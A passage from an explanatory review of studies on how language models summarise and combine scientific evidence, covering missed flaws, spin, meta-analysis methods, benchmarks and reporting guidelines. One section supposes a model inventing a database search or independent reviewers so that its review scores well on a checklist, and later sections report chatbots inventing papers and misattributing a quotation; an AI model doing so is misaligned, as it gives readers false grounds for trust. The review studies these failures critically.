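| People | 86% | Not tested |
| MARG, a team of GPT-4o mini agents | 68% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 64% |
| GPT-4o mini | 49% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 47% | 48% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46% | 48% |

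GPT-4o missed about half the flaws, even though the prompt specified where to look. Its improvement when it was given related papers suggests that it sometimes lacked knowledge of the field's usual standards. In a small check on biomedical papers, experts judged that GPT-4o found 31% of the planted flaws, or 50% when it was given related papers. That check and a similar one on computer networks together had only 32 test cases.

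These were models from 2024, and more recent ones appear to do better. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models with specialists on papers about microbes and cancer. Most of the models' ratings were within one level of the experts' consensus. As scored by GPT-5, the models' written answers also covered most of the key points in a reference that combined three experts' answers.

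The models tended to raise the same limitations as one another, however, while the experts raised different, complementary ones. Asking a second model for limitations may therefore add less than asking a second expert. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) points to a related weakness in model-written peer reviews, which tend to overlook deeper flaws that the reviewed paper does not spell out. Its proposed system uses a separate agent to copy out the limitations that authors state.

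There is good evidence that models also fail to use what they can recognise. In Yun and colleagues' test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly judged whether 97% of the cancer abstracts contained spin, yet spin still raised its benefit ratings more than the experts'. The same was true of the other models that were good at detecting spin. Prompting the models to look for spin before rating the benefit cut the average rise from 3.4 points to 1.1, even though the prompt added no information about the trials.

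Similarly, when asked, models rated the importance of limitations 3.6 out of 5, but their summaries scored only 1.1 for including them.

When a summary omits a limitation that the authors state, or one as visible as spin, the model therefore probably could have recognized it but didn't mention it without being asked. Models from 2024 often could not find flaws that nobody mentions, even when asked. Newer models may do better, and repeating Xu and colleagues' test would measure any improvement.

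### Human writers drop qualifications too

Abstracts of systematic reviews often leave out limitations, although the 2013 guideline *PRISMA for Abstracts* includes the strengths and limitations of the evidence among its 12 items. *Reporting Quality of Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses of Otorhinolaryngologic Articles* (2015) compared 31 reviews from ear, nose and throat journals with 49 from Cochrane's database. In the journal abstracts, 26% reported strengths and limitations adequately, while 87% gave an adequate interpretation of the results. In Cochrane's abstracts the figures were 92% and 98%, so an abstract can be short and still state limitations.

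*Assessment of reporting quality of abstracts of systematic reviews with meta-analysis* (2019) found an equally clear imbalance in 244 abstracts. More than 90% included an interpretation, but only 5% described how the reviewers had assessed risk of bias. A model that follows such an abstract closely will give readers a conclusion without the information needed to judge it.

Whether models do worse than people depends on the people and the task. Spin affected the models more than it affected cancer experts, and Peters and Chin-Yee found broader claims in models' summaries than in summaries specialists wrote for doctors. But in Colder Carras and colleagues' study, ChatGPT discussed quality more often than the researchers did. Nobody seems to have compared models' summaries with press releases about the same papers, although many findings reach the public through press releases.

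Restoring a limitation may not change how people read a result. Yavchitz, Ravaud and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, made two versions of each of 30 review abstracts that favoured a treatment, one with a limitations section of about 27 words and one without. They randomly assigned 300 clinicians who had published clinical trials to read one abstract and rate their confidence in the results from 0 to 10. The average was 4.4 with the limitations section and 4.6 without it, a difference of 0.2 (95% CI -0.4 to 0.7).

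These readers were experts and already sceptical, so they may have assumed most of what the warning said. Its placement may also have weakened it. In the published example, the added section warned that no trial was blinded and that two had closed early, but the next sentence kept the original conclusion that the treatment "significantly increases" the chance of a response. Ter Riet and colleagues found the same pattern in full papers. Of those that acknowledged limitations, 84% did not temper their conclusions to match. A summary of the painkiller trials could likewise report trial B's drop-outs in full and still give its 2.5-point benefit as much weight as trial C's result.

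## How models combine studies that differ in quality or disagree

Someone synthesizing studies, rather than just listing summaries of them, has to decide how much each study should count, explain why the results differ, and judge how certain the combined answer is. With only three painkiller trials, a reader can do this by hand.

### Pooling the three trials

Counting votes gives two trials in favour of the drug and one against. Averaging the three differences gives

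(−1.2 − 2.5 − 0.1) / 3 = −1.27

or about one and a quarter points less pain. Like the vote count, this average ignores the size of the trials.

A meta-analysis usually gives more weight to more precise trials. In a fixed-effect analysis, the weight of a trial is

w = 1 / SE²

where SE is the standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved the result. A 95% confidence interval is normally 3.92 standard errors wide. Trial A's interval is 1.6 points wide, so its standard error is 1.6 / 3.92, or 0.41, and its weight is 6.0.

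| Trial | Difference | Standard error | Weight | Share, fixed-effect | Share, random-effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.2 | 0.41 | 6.0 | 19% | 36% |
| B | −2.5 | 0.82 | 1.5 | 5% | 24% |
| C | −0.1 | 0.20 | 24.0 | 76% | 40% |

The pooled estimate is the weighted average:

(6.0 × −1.2 + 1.5 × −2.5 + 24.0 × −0.1) / 31.5 = −0.42

The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.77 to −0.07. By this method, the drug has a statistically significant effect that many patients would not notice.

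The fixed-effect method assumes that the drug has one true effect and that the trials differ only by chance. A statistic called Q tests that assumption:

Q = Σ w(d − pooled estimate)²

Here d is each trial's difference. If only chance were at work, Q would be around 2, the number of trials minus one. For these trials it is 12.6. Reviewers usually convert Q into I², the share of the variation between results that chance does not explain:

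I² = (12.6 − 2) / 12.6 = 84%

A random-effects analysis drops the assumption. It lets the true effect vary from trial to trial and estimates the average, adding the variance between trials, τ², to each trial's own:

w = 1 / (SE² + τ²)

The most common method of estimating τ² gives 0.88 here, and the pooled estimate is then about −1.1 (95% CI −2.3 to 0.1). This is more than twice the fixed-effect estimate but no longer statistically significant.

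### Why no single number settles the question

The fixed-effect result depends on an assumption that the data contradict. The random-effects result has a different problem, because it gives more weight to trial B, the open-label trial that lost 30% of its patients. When the variation between trials is large, differences in precision matter less and the weights become more even, so trial B's share rises from 5% to 24%, as the last column of the table shows.

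Neither formula takes blinding or drop-outs into account. A reviewer who left out trial B for those reasons would get a random-effects estimate of about −0.6 (−1.7 to 0.5). I² would still be 83%, because the results of trials A and C also differ. No method of averaging can show whether age or length of treatment explains that difference. Three trials are also too few to estimate τ² well, so even these wide intervals are probably too narrow.

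Trials can sometimes be pooled despite a high I². Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, reproduce a Cochrane analysis of two large cholera vaccine trials with an I² of 95%. One trial found 76% fewer cases after two years and the other 45% fewer. The Cochrane reviewers pooled these results into a 64% reduction (risk ratio 0.36, 95% CI 0.16 to 0.81), with moderate certainty. The vaccine worked in both trials and the results differed only in how well, whereas the painkiller trials disagree on whether the drug has any useful effect.

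"Moderate certainty" comes from GRADE, which rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and loses a level for each serious problem, such as risk of bias, conflicting results or a wide confidence interval. The painkiller trials conflict, and the random-effects interval runs from a large benefit to none, so a reviewer might reasonably choose "low". The usual wording for low-certainty evidence is "may", as in "the drug may bring modest relief".

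A model can therefore fail at synthesis even if its arithmetic is correct. Synthesis also requires choosing a method that suits the trials, identifying what that method leaves out and wording the answer accordingly.

### When the balance of evidence changes

Early tests showed that a summary could agree with its sources and still get the overall answer wrong. *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)* tested GPT-3 on 50 Cochrane reviews. GPT-3 summarised the abstracts in each review one at a time, then used those summaries to say what the evidence concluded. Three people with medical training found that the summaries supported most of GPT-3's conclusions, but more than half of the conclusions disagreed with those of the reviews. GPT-3 reported a benefit for most treatments, while the reviews' conclusions were more cautious.

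The researchers suggested that copying was one reason. In over 70% of GPT-3's summaries, at least a quarter of the sentences closely matched the input. A sentence copied from trial A is supported by that trial but can still contradict the combined results of all three trials.

A model's conclusion can match an expert's by chance, even if the model didn't combine the studies. *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* (DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) tests for this more directly by changing the evidence and checking whether the summary changes too. For example, removing trial C moves the fixed-effect estimate for the painkiller from −0.42 to −1.46. If the model reaches the same conclusion with and without trial C, it has not taken that trial into account.

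They tested older summarising models and GPT-4 on film reviews and on Cochrane reviews. For films, the right answer was the share of critics who liked the film. For Cochrane reviews, it was whether the meta-analysis had found a significant effect, and a program called RobotReviewer inferred from each summary whether it reported one. The researchers made two kinds of change:

- They shuffled the order of the inputs, which should make no difference. The conclusions of most models shifted with the order, GPT-4's less than most.
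- They removed some of the inputs so that the right answer changed. For films, they deleted a growing share of the positive or negative reviews. For 139 Cochrane reviews with conflicting evidence, they removed the trials that would tip the pooled result from significant to non-significant, or the reverse.

| GPT-4's summaries | Original inputs | After removing some inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Films: correlation with the critics' verdict | 0.90 | 0.68 |
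| Cochrane reviews: matched the pooled result | 64% | 53% |

The models tended to swing between favourable and unfavourable summaries of a film and to miss smaller changes in the critics' opinions.

The medical result is weaker evidence than it looks. RobotReviewer's reading matched the statistics for only 69% of human-written summaries, so many of the apparent errors may come from RobotReviewer rather than the summaries being tested. The test also treats results on either side of the significance threshold as opposites. Removing one trial can move a result just across the threshold, even though a careful summary might hardly need to change.

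The wording of the request also mattered. When DeYoung and colleagues first asked GPT-4 to summarise a film's reviews, it summarised them one by one. They got closer to an overall verdict by adding an example, asking for an opinionated summary and telling the model to use its own words. A request to "summarise these studies" may likewise produce a list, because it can reasonably be read as asking for one.

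They proposed generating several different summaries, picking one that agreed with the expected overall result, and giving no answer if none did. This improved the film summaries of every model they tried it on. For the Cochrane reviews, Pegasus, one of the older models, matched the pooled results somewhat better by one measure but gave no answer for 36% of the reviews. A more serious problem was that the program worked out the expected medical result by majority vote among the studies. For the painkiller, it would have selected a summary reporting a significant benefit, by two trials to one.

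### Uncertain evidence and flawed studies

Polzak and colleagues made the answers easier to score by replacing free text with five options. Their collection, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews, such as whether strokes are more or less common with one treatment than with another. The options are "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data". Each model received the studies on which the reviewers based their answer, as full papers where the licence allowed and otherwise as abstracts. The researchers kept only questions for which the supplied text included the numbers from studies carrying at least 75% of the statistical weight.

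They tested 24 models, all from 2025 or earlier. DeepSeek V3 did best, matching the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions, followed by GPT-4.1 on 60.4%. There were 53 questions that every model got wrong. Neither medical training nor intermediate reasoning consistently helped, and accuracy generally fell as the studies got longer.

Every model did poorly when the right answer was "uncertain effect". The models seldom chose that option and often confused it with "no difference". A narrow interval around zero, like trial C's, supports "no difference", but a wide one leaves the effect uncertain.

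Two of the questions that all 24 models got wrong show opposite mistakes. The first compared daily COVID-19 testing of school contacts with ten days of isolation. DeepSeek V3 answered "no difference" because the only study had found none. The Cochrane reviewers had called the effect uncertain, because the confidence interval was wide and staff test results were missing for about a fifth of the schools. The model had the full paper but mentioned neither problem. It also relied on a result for infections with symptoms, although the question was about all infections.

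The other question was about fluid-filled cysts after surgery, with and without a drain. Two studies appeared to disagree. DeepSeek V3, which had accepted a weak study in the school question, didn't try to resolve the disagreement and answered "uncertain effect". The reviewers had pooled the two studies and found no significant difference.

Accuracy rose with the certainty of the evidence and with the share of studies that individually pointed to the right answer. DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of the questions where every study pointed to the right answer and on 41% of those where none did. Polzak and colleagues interpret this as models not being sceptical enough of individual studies. But part of the gap comes from their method, because they used DeepSeek V3 itself to decide what each study pointed to. If it misread a study on its own, it probably misread it in the full set too.

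Models had difficulty even when they did not have to combine studies, since none reached 60% on questions with a single study. Telling them how to appraise a study did not reliably help. Under a second prompt, the models had to give each study's design, population and level of evidence before answering. This helped the five weakest models, but DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by almost 20%. The models also had to answer from their own summaries of the studies under that prompt, so they may have lost details they needed.

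Results were similar when models wrote free-text conclusions. In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) had seven models write the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses from the abstracts of the included studies. A panel of three LLMs, including one of the tested models (o4-mini), scored each conclusion against the original from 0 to 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at about 3.2, but it scored 2.9 when given only the title of the meta-analysis and a prompt to reason in steps. Much of the score therefore seems to come from information about the topic from its training.

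The researchers also reversed the factual claims in every abstract. All seven models wrote conclusions that followed the false claims, and their scores fell to around 1. Ha and colleagues call this a universal vulnerability. But if all the sources agree, a model can contradict them only by drawing on its training data, and a user who asks for a summary of the supplied papers may not want that. Reversing one abstract in ten would be a better test of whether a model can identify a doubtful study among sound ones.

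### Wording a conclusion to match its certainty

Models now often search for the evidence themselves. If they find a published systematic review on the question, they can report its conclusion without combining any studies.

Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, hid Cochrane reviews and anything published after the review in question so that systems couldn't find the finished review. They then split each answer into single claims and compared these with the review. Precision measured how many of the system's claims the review supported, with a penalty for contradictions, and recall measured how many of the review's conclusions the answer covered. The best of eight systems, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, had a combined score of 0.337 out of 1. Every system scored 0.02 to 0.17 higher when it could find the finished review.

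Factors other than poor synthesis could also lower these scores. A system may not find the right studies, the filter may remove some legitimate sources, and a true claim counts against the system if the review does not mention the point. The results for consumer tools such as Google's AI Overview and OpenEvidence are harder to explain this way, because these tools could find the finished reviews. They still scored only between 0.36 and 0.52, and some of their claims contradicted the reviews.

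A model can also name the right level of certainty and then word the finding too strongly. Gumus (2026), in *EvidenceAgentBench*, tested four open-weight models that searched for evidence on 65 questions from 50 Cochrane reviews, all published between July and October 2026. An LLM judge checked several features of each answer, including whether its wording fitted the GRADE level:

| Certainty | Expected wording | Answers that missed it |
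|---|---|---|
| High | A plain statement | 10% |
| Moderate | "Probably" or "likely" | 29% |
| Low | "May" or "might" | 48% |
| Very low | "Very uncertain" | 5% |

The models almost always got the direction of the effect right and gave a certainty rating within one level of the reviewers'. Of the answers that missed the expected wording, 92% stated an acceptable level of certainty. A typical mistake was to call the evidence low-certainty but omit "may" from the claim that a treatment "makes little or no difference". Most of these errors were overstatements. Even when models had read the Cochrane review, the effect was worded too strongly in 18% of their answers.

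A model that is given the review only has to carry over a judgement that experts have already made, so this is more a failure of summarising than of synthesis. When Gumus hid the reviews, average scores on the same questions fell from 0.82–0.88 to 0.32–0.57, partly because some models kept searching until they ran out of messages and never answered. An AI assistant examined 17 of the failed answers and found that 10 expressed less certainty than the reviewers had, while only two claimed too much. Those models had accurately reported the studies they found but could not see the reviewers' overall rating.

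These are early results. Gumus wrote the scoring criteria alone, physicians had not yet checked them, and the test included none of the leading commercial models. About half of the overstatements were plain claims of "little or no difference", and Gumus leaves the physicians to decide whether to penalize these.

Weak synthesis also occurs outside medicine. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scored reports that three commercial systems wrote for 101 research requests, from business planning to history. Failures to combine information or meet unstated expectations together made up 45 to 50% of the total. The systems did much better at presenting information clearly.

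### A synthesis of 102 articles

Al Kalbani and colleagues ran the test closest to what researchers ask of a chat assistant. They gave three tools the same 102 full papers on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe, and had experts read the results. One of the researchers had led a published review of the same papers, which found that authors use the term for different things, so a good synthesis had to deal with that disagreement.

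The tools were Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol; Claude Code, a similar agent from Anthropic, running Claude Opus 5; and NotebookLM, a Google product that answers from documents the user uploads. All runs took place in July and August 2026. Each tool first filled in a database with 17 fields for every article, then wrote a synthesis on ten themes, including areas of agreement, unsupported assumptions and gaps in the research.

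The database served as a test of whether a tool could tell which articles deserved the most weight. Only 18 of the 102 articles discussed the Spanish plume in any depth, and the other 84 mentioned it in passing. All three tools recognised the 18, but Codex and NotebookLM also classed more than three-quarters of the passing mentions as substantial discussions, and Claude Code did so for 40%. The synthesis prompt included an instruction to give analytical studies more weight than passing mentions, which a tool cannot follow reliably if it confuses the two.

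Two experts on severe storms then rated the syntheses without knowing which tool had written each one. Reviewer A had led the published review, and reviewer B had not worked on it. They scored each theme from 1 to 5 on five criteria, and the table shows two of the criteria and the overall average.

| Reviewer | Tool | Veracity | Insight | Average of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 |
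| A | Codex | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| A | Claude Code | 4.3 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| B | NotebookLM | 3.7 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| B | Codex | 3.8 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| B | Claude Code | 3.6 | 2.5 | 2.8 |

Both reviewers rated every tool higher for veracity than for insight. The gap was always more than a point in reviewer B's ratings, and B called the texts "fine, but quite uninsightful". The gap was smaller in reviewer A's ratings, at only 0.1 for Claude Code. The evidence that the syntheses lacked insight therefore comes mostly from reviewer B.

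The reviewers agreed more clearly about overconfidence. Under the prompt, the tools could call something a consensus only if the sources demonstrated it. NotebookLM's synthesis still contained the phrase "absolute consensus", and reviewer A found that all three tools used unusually strong language in the section on areas of agreement. One synthesis also described the plume as warm and moist, as several of the articles do, but in the original definition the plume is warm, dry air above a moist layer. The tool repeated a common error, in a form of vote counting, where an expert would have given more weight to the article that defined the term.

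Citing more articles did not produce a better-focused synthesis. Claude Code cited all 18 of the substantial articles, but it also cited 61 of the others. Codex cited 27 articles, 13 of them substantial.

In the databases, every quotation from Codex and Claude Code appeared word for word in the right article, but NotebookLM had altered 7 of its 101 quotations. A script could check these because each database row gave one quotation and its page. In the syntheses, reviewer A had to find and check the quotations by hand. Codex had used none, and all the Claude Code quotations that reviewer A checked were accurate. NotebookLM had used two. One had the wrong page number, and the other was a sentence from a referee's comment on an article's manuscript, which NotebookLM attributed to the article itself, on a page that does not exist.

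Al Kalbani and colleagues think their own prompt partly caused the lack of insight, which is plausible but untested. All of its grounding rules penalised unsupported statements, and none rewarded justified interpretation. The tools had to label every statement as a finding, an author's interpretation or an inference across articles. Only the last label left room for synthesis, and the prompt did not define it.

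The answers on research gaps suggest that some of the tools could reason across articles when the task required it. NotebookLM listed gaps that authors had already pointed out. Codex and Claude Code also inferred gaps from what the articles lacked, and several of these were close to the recommendations in the published review. For this theme, the tools were explicitly asked to identify what was missing from the literature, which they couldn't do by summarising one article at a time.

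The two reviewers gave the same score only 24% of the time, and reviewer A's scores were 0.94 points higher on average. Reviewer A ranked Claude Code well ahead, while reviewer B ranked Codex slightly ahead. Reviewer A had led the published review and may have preferred a synthesis that resembled it. Nobody rated a human-written synthesis under the same conditions, so the scores do not show how far the tools fell short of an expert. The test also covered only one topic, with one run per tool, and newer models have since appeared. The prompts are public, so anyone with access to the articles can repeat the test.

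## How model-written reviews compare with reporting guidelines

Readers of a synthesis need to know how its writer found, judged and combined the studies, and reporting guidelines list the details the writer should include. Researchers have begun to compare model-written reviews with these guidelines. The comparison is fair only for steps that the model or its user could have taken.

### What PRISMA and SWiM ask for

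*The PRISMA 2020 statement* (Page, McKenzie and colleagues, 2021) lists 27 items to report in a systematic review, from its title to the availability of its data. The list is meant for reviews of health treatments, but many of the items suit other subjects. *Synthesis without meta-analysis (SWiM) in systematic reviews* (Campbell, McKenzie and colleagues, 2020) adds nine more for reviews that combine numerical results without a meta-analysis. Campbell and colleagues avoided the term "narrative synthesis" because reviews of that kind often leave their methods unclear.

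The table covers the items a summary most often needs. The last column gives statements that could truthfully accompany a summary of the three painkiller trials if a user chose the papers and a model compared them in words.

| Question | PRISMA 2020 | SWiM | Truthful statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How did the writer find the studies? | Every source, the date of each last search and the full search strategies | Not covered | The user supplied three papers, and nobody searched for others. |
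| How did the writer group them? | The inclusion criteria and the groups | The groups, the reasons for them and any later changes | Trial C stands apart because its participants were over 65. |
| How did the writer appraise them? | The tool, the number of assessors and the result for each study | Any criteria for giving some studies priority | Trial B counts for less because it was open label and lost 30% of its participants. Nobody used a formal risk-of-bias tool. |
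| How did the writer combine the results? | The method, the reason for choosing it and all the results | The common measure, the method and its justification | All three differences are on a ten-point pain scale. Nobody pooled them. |
| How certain is the conclusion? | The method of assessment and a rating for each outcome | The same | The trials conflict, so the conclusion is uncertain. Nobody gave it a GRADE rating. |

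Some of these items guard against choices that writers make after seeing the results. For example, Campbell and colleagues ask writers to report any change to the planned groups, because the findings may have influenced it.

The guidelines also state which question each method of synthesis can answer. Counting the trials whose results favour the drug, whether or not those results are statistically significant, shows only whether there is any evidence of an effect. All three painkiller trials favour the drug, but even if it did nothing, three trials would all point in the same direction a quarter of the time (2 × ½ × ½ × ½).

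A chatbot's summary is usually closer in length to an abstract than to a full review, so PRISMA's 12-item checklist for abstracts suits it better than the full checklist. Seven items can apply to a summary of supplied papers: the question, the method of appraisal, the method of synthesis, the studies included, the main results, the limitations of the evidence and the interpretation. The other five (title, inclusion criteria, sources searched, funding and registration) usually make sense only for a planned systematic review.

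### Unreported, undone and invented steps

If a summary of the painkiller trials does not mention risk of bias, the model may have assessed it in its intermediate reasoning and left it out of the answer, or it may never have assessed it. The reader cannot tell which from the summary. Adding a sentence is enough to fix the omission if the model made the assessment, but otherwise the assessment still has to be done.

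The model could also write that two reviewers independently assessed every trial with Cochrane's tool when nobody did. Inventing a step is worse than omitting one because it gives readers a false reason to trust the result.

A model-written review can score higher on a reporting checklist by describing a search that never happened. If a user gives a model five papers and asks for a systematic review, one answer might begin, "The user chose these five papers, and nobody searched for others," and another, "A search of PubMed and Embase to March 2026 found 1,204 records, of which five met the criteria." Someone scoring only the text would give the second answer credit for naming its sources, dating the search and reporting how many records it found. The first answer, although it is the only true one, would get little or no credit for those items.

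A fair score would therefore leave out steps that were impossible and check the others against a record of what happened. An agent that searches a database through software can leave a log of its queries to check against, but a chatbot's later account of its own search is not such a record.

PRISMA does not help much in distinguishing steps that reviewers skipped from steps they took but did not report. *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration* (Page, Moher and colleagues, 2021) mostly sets requirements for reporting steps that reviewers took, and reviewers decide for themselves whether to mention a step they skipped. Registration is an exception, since reviewers should state if a review was unregistered. In a model-written summary, it would also be useful to state plainly which search and appraisal steps nobody did.

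Page and colleagues want "systematic review" in the title because looser terms, such as "literature review", do not show whether the review used systematic methods. When a model labels a summary of five supplied papers a "systematic review", the label implies a search and a selection process that did not take place.

### Six chatbots and one published review

In *Human researchers are superior to large language models*, Sollini, Pini and colleagues compared chatbots with a systematic review that their group had published. The review covered actinium-225 therapy, which uses a radioactive substance to attack tumour cells, for advanced prostate cancer. It included 18 studies from an initial 4,362 references.

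The chatbots had three separate tasks:

1. They searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, and applied the review's inclusion criteria.
2. They extracted 11 entries from each of the 18 studies, such as the design, the patients' characteristics and the main results.
3. They wrote the whole review from the 18 articles and the human team's finished tables and figures.

Sollini and colleagues gave every chatbot the correct materials for the second and third tasks, so a poor search could not affect the later scores. They ran the tasks in February 2025 with five chatbots and again in April with six. In the table, each arrow runs from February to April.

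| Chatbot | Correct papers found (of 18) | Invented papers | Correct table entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 8 → 9 | 10 → 0 | 43% → 50% |
| Claude | No access to PubMed | None | 92% → 82% |
| DeepSeek | 5 → 2 | 3 → 0 | Failed → 93% |
| Gemini | 0 → 13 | 30 → 0 | Failed → 91% |
| Le Chat | 2 → 3 | 0 → 0 | 89% → 79% |
| Grok (April only) | 8 | 1 | Not scored |

The number of invented papers fell from 43 to one in two months, and Gemini went from finding no correct papers to 13. Grok has no extraction score because it found the published review online and returned that review's table.

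Claude's share of correct entries fell by ten points between the two rounds, even though the version was the same. A single run of each model is therefore not enough to distinguish the effect of an update from ordinary variation between runs.

Writing was the weakest task. Five people rated each section of the drafts as appropriate, partially appropriate or inappropriate. Some titles were rated fully appropriate, but no other section was in either round. The methods section was rated inappropriate in every draft except Claude's, where it was partially appropriate, and only Claude supplied a reference list. DeepSeek's main text was 487 words long, compared with 4,252 in the published review. The drafts did not clearly improve between rounds. Scores for sections other than the title stayed the same or fell, and the article gives conflicting counts of acceptable titles for April, with five of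 six in its text and two of six in its table.

Sollini and colleagues report that the drafts often lacked core PRISMA elements even when the prose looked polished. But they scored whole sections by their agreement with the published review, and counted 70% agreement as appropriate. The scores do not show which checklist items were missing, or whether a faulty methods section left out the search or described one that never happened.

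The methods section was also an odd test, because people had done the searching and screening, and the chatbots had to describe it from the included articles, three tables and seven figures. If those materials lacked a detail, such as the exact search terms, a chatbot could only omit it or invent it.

To test critical appraisal, the researchers also built a custom version of ChatGPT, gave it documents on how to appraise studies, and had it rate the risk of bias in the 18 articles. It agreed with the human ratings 56% of the time, with a kappa of 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A review with those ratings could still satisfy PRISMA's items on risk of bias, because it would name a tool and give a result for every study. This is why Page and colleagues warn against using PRISMA to judge how well reviewers did their work.

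The title's claim that human researchers are superior is stronger than the study design supports. The chatbots were scored against the published review, so the human team could not lose a point, even where another team might have chosen or rated studies differently. The comparison also used only one review, on a narrow subject. Sollini and colleagues acknowledge the risk of bias in using their own review, and note that three of the chatbots' evaluators were not among its authors.

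They also used simple prompts to imitate researchers with no special skill in prompting. The results are best read as a baseline for untrained users in early 2025. Some of the chatbots could take only a few articles at a time, whereas each tool that Al Kalbani and colleagues tested in mid-2026 processed 102.

The chatbots' clear advantage was speed. They produced a draft in about five minutes, while the human team took 30 hours. They finished extraction in between 15 minutes and two hours, while the human team took four hours.

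### Research reports without critical appraisal

Several AI products now search for papers and write a structured report on them. Thomas criticises one such output in *Critiquing and evaluating this new generation of LLM-based evidence synthesis tools*, undated slides from the EPPI Centre, an evidence-synthesis group at University College London. The output has "the appearance of a research report", but its search was incomplete, it had "no critical appraisal", and it summarised primary studies together with systematic reviews. Combining the two can count a trial twice, once on its own and once within a review.

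Thomas's slides criticize examples without counting how often the faults occur, and newer products may do better. But the point about appearance agrees with the findings of Sollini and colleagues, who warn that correct scientific language and a tidy structure can mislead readers who are not experts. Headings such as "Methods" and "Limitations" lead readers to expect an appraisal, so its absence is easier to miss than in a chatbot's two-paragraph answer.

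### How well people report their methods

Human reviewers often fall short of the guidelines too. Campbell and colleagues estimate that 32% of systematic reviews of health treatments and programmes contain no meta-analysis, and earlier work had found serious failings in such reviews. Many did not describe their method of synthesis, clearly link their conclusions to the data or properly report the limitations of the synthesis. Pizard and colleagues cite a count in which 274 of 328 software engineering reviews also reported their synthesis methods poorly.

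A fair comparison would score human and model-written reviews on the same items, although the same omission can have different consequences. If a published review does not explain how it synthesized its studies, readers can look for the protocol or write to the authors. Asking a chatbot how it synthesized the studies may produce only a plausible explanation, unless the software kept a record.

It is also unclear how to get people to follow the guidelines. Observational studies link use of the 2009 version of PRISMA with more complete reporting, but this may be because careful authors are more likely to use it. Page and colleagues say that researchers have proposed 31 strategies for improving adherence but have evaluated only 11, mostly in studies at high risk of bias.

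### What the RAISE guidance allows

The main guidance on using AI in this work is RAISE (Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis). According to Thomas and Hair's April 2026 slides, *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, the RAISE group posted a first version in September 2024 and expanded it in summer 2025 into three papers, on recommendations for practice, building and evaluating tools, and selecting and using them. By April 2026 the group had updated the papers twice and submitted them to a journal.

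Cochrane and three other organisations that publish or support evidence syntheses back the aims of RAISE. Under their joint position statement (Flemyng, 2025), authors may use AI if they can show that it will not compromise the rigour of the review, and they remain responsible for the result. They must declare any AI that makes or suggests judgements, including AI that combines data from two or more studies, rates the certainty of evidence or drafts text on its overall strength. They generally do not have to declare AI that corrects spelling or grammar.

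A declaration of this kind provides information that a completed PRISMA checklist could omit. For example, a review might correctly report a GRADE rating of "low" without revealing that a model proposed the rating and nobody checked it.

In *Right tool, right job*, a Cochrane article from June 2026, Flemyng gives the current recommendation for all LLM-based tools as "proceed with mitigations". Review authors must either check the output themselves or test the tool within their own review. Thomas and Hair list text drafting as a use that needs checking, and screening, data extraction and quality assessment as uses that need testing. One of their slides reads, in full, "Summarisation is not synthesis".

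Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a guide from a company that sells review software, gives a stricter reading of the April 2026 text. By its account, RAISE rates LLMs "not acceptable" for combining numerical results across studies, and advises against using them to summarise several studies or interpret the results. They are better suited to summarising single elements of one study, such as the treatment. The company stresses that this is its own interpretation. This reading may be compatible with Flemyng's if "proceed with mitigations" applies to a tool as a whole and the stricter ratings apply to particular uses.

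According to the guide's explanation of the slogan, a model that only summarises text does not check whether the studies can validly be combined or test whether the result holds up. The argument is less convincing as a claim about a permanent limit, because a model can also write code for a meta-analysis and rerun it without trial B. Someone would still have to check that the analysis suited the trials.

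RAISE does not settle how accurate a tool must be. Flemyng says there is no consensus on what counts as "good enough" and points to CESAR as one attempt to set thresholds. CESAR, a Cochrane project testing AI tools on about 15 review updates, will stop using a data-extraction tool if its sensitivity falls below 92% or if more than 3% of its output contains major errors. The project's published thresholds cover screening, extraction and ease of use, but not critical appraisal, synthesis or the writing of the review.

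## What changes in the prompt can and cannot fix

Someone who gets a poor summary of trials A, B and C can't retrain the model but can rewrite the prompt. Advice on rewriting prompts is far more common than tests of that advice. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, a review of research on rewriting health information for patients, found only one study that had systematically compared general prompts with specific ones.

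The table sorts common prompt changes by the fault they address. In a controlled comparison, researchers give a model the same texts with and without a given change.

| Change to the prompt | Fault it addresses | Controlled comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A general plea for accuracy | Exaggerated or unsupported claims | Yes, with conflicting results |
| An instruction to keep hedges | Claims that sound too certain | Yes, on hospital notes |
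| A list of required details | Omission | Yes, on abstracts of single trials |
| A role, such as "expert reviewer" | Shallow appraisal | Yes, on general questions |
| Worked examples | Wrong form or method | None on summaries of several papers |
| A grounding rule | Invented content | Only together with other instructions |
| "Use your own words" | Copying | None on supplied papers |
| A request to compare studies | Weak synthesis | Yes, on two to four abstracts |

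### Accuracy and hedges

Asking the model to be accurate is the easiest change, but it is unreliable. Most models in Peters and Chin-Yee's test broadened findings more often when the prompt warned against inaccuracies, while a similar instruction slightly reduced distortion in Belem and colleagues' test of newer models. A general request for accuracy also doesn't specify which errors to avoid, such as dropping the word "may".

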